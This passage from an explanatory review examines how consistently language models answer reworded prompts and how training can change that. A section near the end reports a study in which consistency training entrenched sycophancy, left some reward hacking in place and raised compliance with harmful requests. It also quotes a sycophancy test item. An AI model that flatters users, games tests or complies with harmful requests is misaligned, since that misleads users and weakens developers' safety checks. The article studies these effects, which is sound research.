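| Arithmetic problems | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Long factual texts | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Programming | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
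| Short factual questions | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Common sense | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| School statistics | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

On most of these tasks, agreement was a much better guide than the models' stated confidence, but on school statistics it was little better than guessing.

Paraphrasing did slightly worse than repeating the identical prompt on all six. Wu and colleagues suspect that the language models that write the paraphrases sometimes change the meaning, a problem that adding a harmless sentence avoids. Someone who only wants a warning about a doubtful answer might therefore do as well by sending the same prompt again, though they wouldn't learn whether the wording matters.

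Agreement is also a poor estimate of the chance that an answer is right. On the short factual questions, which were very hard for most of the models, treating paraphrase agreement as a probability gave a calibration error of 41 percentage points. The extra sentence reduced this to 17 points. Wu and colleagues attribute the larger error to models that repeat the same wrong answer however often someone asks.

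They call a question "biased" if the models' average accuracy on it is below the median but their consistency is above it. School statistics had a large cluster of such questions, which they interpret as a sign of misconceptions the models share. The averages can't quite establish that, because a question that half the models always got right and the other half always got wrong would also combine high consistency with middling accuracy.

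Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, give a starker example of a consistent mistake. They measure agreement as

(number of paraphrases that get the most common answer) / (number of paraphrases),

and average this over all questions. Their model was the tiny Qwen3-0.6B. They removed about a third of its parameters in stages, while training it to imitate a larger model. Asked for the largest planet, the original model gave Jupiter, Neptune, Saturn and other answers, with an agreement of 0.2. The smaller version answered "the largest planet is the sun" to six paraphrases, which raised the agreement to 0.6.

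Flouro and Chadwick's headline result is that average agreement rose from 23.8% to 55.9%. In their second test, agreement rose only from 0.30 to 0.32 on 50 school maths questions and fell from 0.44 to 0.23 on 50 factual questions. They mention that the original model's answers varied in format, so some of the disagreement may not have been about the answers themselves. They also work for a company with a patent pending on this research. The paper's title is true largely by definition, because they don't count a false answer as a hallucination if the model gives it consistently.

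### What a model gains by agreeing with itself

Developers can also train a model to be more consistent. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, point out that ordinary training judges each answer separately. Nothing in it directly penalizes a model for answering two wordings differently. They propose scoring answers in pairs, with a function φ. For two paraphrases, φ is 0 if the answers are equivalent and −1 if they aren't. One version of their training objective is to maximize

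L + λ × (average φ),

where L is the ordinary objective, such as how well the model reproduces correct answers, and λ sets how much consistency matters.

L has to be there because a model could get a perfect φ by answering "it depends" to everything. But even for a model that gives real answers, consistency can pull the wrong way. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in a share p of wordings and gives the same wrong answer in the rest. Two wordings picked at random then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so

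average φ = −2p(1 − p).

The slope of this function is 4p − 2, which is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. Training on φ alone would therefore push the model towards whichever answer most wordings already produce, right or wrong.

Adding L helps, but not always enough. If L is p, the slope becomes 1 + λ(4p − 2), where λ is the weight on consistency. Training with λ = 1 still makes the model worse on questions that it gets right in fewer than a quarter of wordings, but this doesn't happen when λ is one half or less. Real training is more complicated, but the calculation shows why a developer can't just increase the weight on consistency and expect better answers.

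Pres and colleagues recognize the danger of trivial solutions and warn that strict consistency could hurt performance on tasks where the answer should change with the context. They are optimistic partly because they think judging whether two answers agree is easier than producing consistent ones, so a language model could do the judging. But such judges are also sensitive to wording, which would add noise to the training.

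### Training on many wordings

Sadrieh compared several training methods on four models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. The study trained the models on 48 datasets, each with several human-written templates, and tested them on 11 datasets with tasks they hadn't been trained on.

One finding concerns what kind of problem training has to solve. If some templates were simply bad, users could learn to avoid them. To check this, Sadrieh compared two gaps. One is the gap between the best and worst template for each example, averaged over all examples. The other is the gap between the best and worst template for the dataset as a whole. The share of the problem that comes from particular combinations of template and example is

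1 − (gap for the whole dataset) / (average gap for single examples).

If a dataset has two questions and each of two templates works for a different one, both templates have an accuracy of 50%, so the gap for the dataset is zero and the share is 100%. If one template works for both questions and the other for neither, the share is zero.

The average was 54%, but it was above 70% on two datasets and only 15% on one where a few templates were bad for almost every example. So choosing the best template for a dataset would typically remove less than half of the gap, which helps explain why general advice on phrasing works so poorly.

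Sadrieh then looked at how different wordings affect a model during training. For each of a model's parameters, training calculates a gradient, which indicates whether to raise or lower the parameter and how strongly. For 57% of the parameters in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, at least two wordings gave gradients with opposite signs. Averaging the gradients, as ordinary training does, cancelled about a fifth of their size.

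The wordings agreed much more than chance would predict. With five wordings, about the average number here, random directions would conflict on 94% of parameters, compared with the 57% observed.

To reduce the conflict, Sadrieh adapted two existing methods for combining models. The first, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest fifth of each wording's gradients. For each parameter, it then finds the direction with the greater total strength and averages only the gradients that point that way. If three wordings give gradients of +3, +2 and −1, the ordinary average is about 1.3, while Prompt-TIES gives 2.5. The second, Prompt-DARE, discards a random fifth of the gradients instead.

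On the two small models, where Sadrieh trained all the parameters, both methods cut the variance across wordings roughly in half. The smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, also became more accurate, but the Llama model lost some accuracy. On the two 8-billion-parameter models, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added weights, the advantage disappeared. Those models varied much less anyway, whichever method Sadrieh used.

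Sadrieh's measure of variance could make a training method look better than it is if the method makes a model consistently wrong. If a model answers an example correctly in a share p of its wordings, the variance for that example is p(1 − p). This is zero when every answer is wrong, so Sadrieh excluded such examples to keep a model that always fails from looking reliable. But an example is also excluded if training turns its mixed answers into all wrong ones. Sadrieh inspected six examples on which a model trained in the ordinary way had been very unstable. With Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer to every wording in four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

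Mixing all the paraphrases into the training data in random order gave the best accuracy on three of the four models. It beat training on a single wording by 1.4 to 4.1 points on a measure of overlap with the correct answer, though it didn't reliably reduce variance. Another method, closer to the proposal by Pres and colleagues, penalizes a model when its output probabilities differ between paraphrases. It was the best method on every measure for the larger Llama model, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on one wording. Sadrieh's explanation is that the consistency it taught didn't carry over to new tasks.

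### Rewarding similar information

Training on paraphrases requires a correct answer for each example, and many requests for advice don't have one. In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) tried to avoid this requirement by using reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. They gave a 1-billion-parameter Llama model pairs of questions about jobs and investments that differed only in the person's gender, such as "I am a boy" and "I am a girl". They rewarded the model for giving more information and for giving similar amounts in both answers.

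They measured information by Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where p(v) is the share of the text made up of symbol v. This measures how varied the text is, not what it means. "Sell the shares and keep the bonds" and "sell the bonds and keep the shares" have exactly the same entropy, so a model could give these two answers to two customers and get full marks for consistency.

| Average entropy of answers | Male version | Female version | p-value of the difference |
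|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, before training | 4.56 | 4.62 | 0.07 |
| Jobs, after training | 4.56 | 4.56 | 0.84 |
| Investments, before training | 4.35 | 4.56 | 0.16 |
| Investments, after training | 4.45 | 4.48 | 0.72 |

Training narrowed both gaps, but neither had been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Prabhune and colleagues didn't test whether the advice was good, and they note that entropy may not capture what users value.

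The evidence is stronger for training on paraphrases than for reinforcement learning, because Sadrieh checked whether the models' answers were correct on tasks they hadn't been trained on. Reinforcement learning could still be useful for open-ended advice, but it needs a reward that depends on what the answers recommend. The choice of prompts also matters, because a person's gender is sometimes relevant, for example in a question about health, and identical answers could then be a mistake.

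### When the habit is a bad one

Consistency training can also strengthen sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, first trained models to misbehave in one of four ways and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. To produce sycophancy, they trained models on conversations in which a user suggested the correct answer to a maths problem and the model confirmed it. The test was whether the model would also confirm a wrong answer, for instance that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8. (It is 6.)

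Consistency training reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, in only 25% of 174 runs. It reduced "reward hacking" (gaming a test instead of doing the task) in 63% of runs and "emergent misalignment" (broad misbehaviour that develops after training on a narrow set of bad examples) in 72%. The researchers suggest that reward hacking is unstable because it takes many forms, while sycophancy is one simple habit that persists through almost any change of prompt.

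One of the methods resembles training on paraphrases. It takes a neutral question, such as a request for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and adds a user's wrong guess of 14. The model then learns to answer the version with the guess as it answered the neutral one. This should teach an ordinary model to ignore the guess, but a model whose answers to neutral questions are already sycophantic learns to repeat those answers. Sycophancy rose by 10 points on average with this method, although the result varied too much between runs to be conclusive. A related method, which matches the model's internal activity instead of its answers, raised sycophancy by 19 points and lowered reward hacking by 55.

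The warning applies mainly to models that are already sycophantic. Among the Llama 3.1 models, consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points in the raw versions but had almost no average effect in the versions trained to follow instructions, which are closer to the chatbots people use. Africa and Mani also note that earlier researchers got good results from both methods with normally behaved models.

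Another side effect of consistency training was greater compliance with harmful requests. On a test of such compliance, scored from 0 to 1, the models' average rose from 0.003 before the training to 0.113 afterwards, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. A developer who tested for safety only before this training would have missed the change.

### Would users predict the model better?

All of these training studies measured models rather than users. Sadrieh, like Prabhune and colleagues, justifies the work partly by saying that inconsistent answers undermine trust, but neither study tested whether training made the models easier for people to predict. Prabhune and colleagues list user satisfaction studies as future work.

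Training a model to be more consistent across wordings should make users' expectations more accurate. Suppose people who have seen one success believe that a new wording has a 90% chance of working, whatever model they are using. With the hypothetical Model B, where the true chance is 78%, they are 12 points too confident. If training raised the true chance to 90%, their belief would be accurate without their having to learn anything about the model. The benefit would be limited to rewordings, because users could still infer little from one success about whether the model can do a different task.

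To test how consistency affects users' judgment of a model, researchers would need two versions with the same average accuracy, one more consistent across paraphrases than the other. Participants would see how a version answered one wording, estimate its chance of success with another, and decide whether to use the next answer without checking it. The researchers would need to measure the accuracy of those estimates and count the wrong answers that participants accepted. People were more likely to accept answers from the fictitious model Theta when the answers didn't contradict themselves, so a model that repeats the same mistake in every wording could mislead more people than one whose answers vary. A developer who reports that training has made a model more consistent should therefore also report how many questions went from mixed answers to always right, and how many to always wrong.
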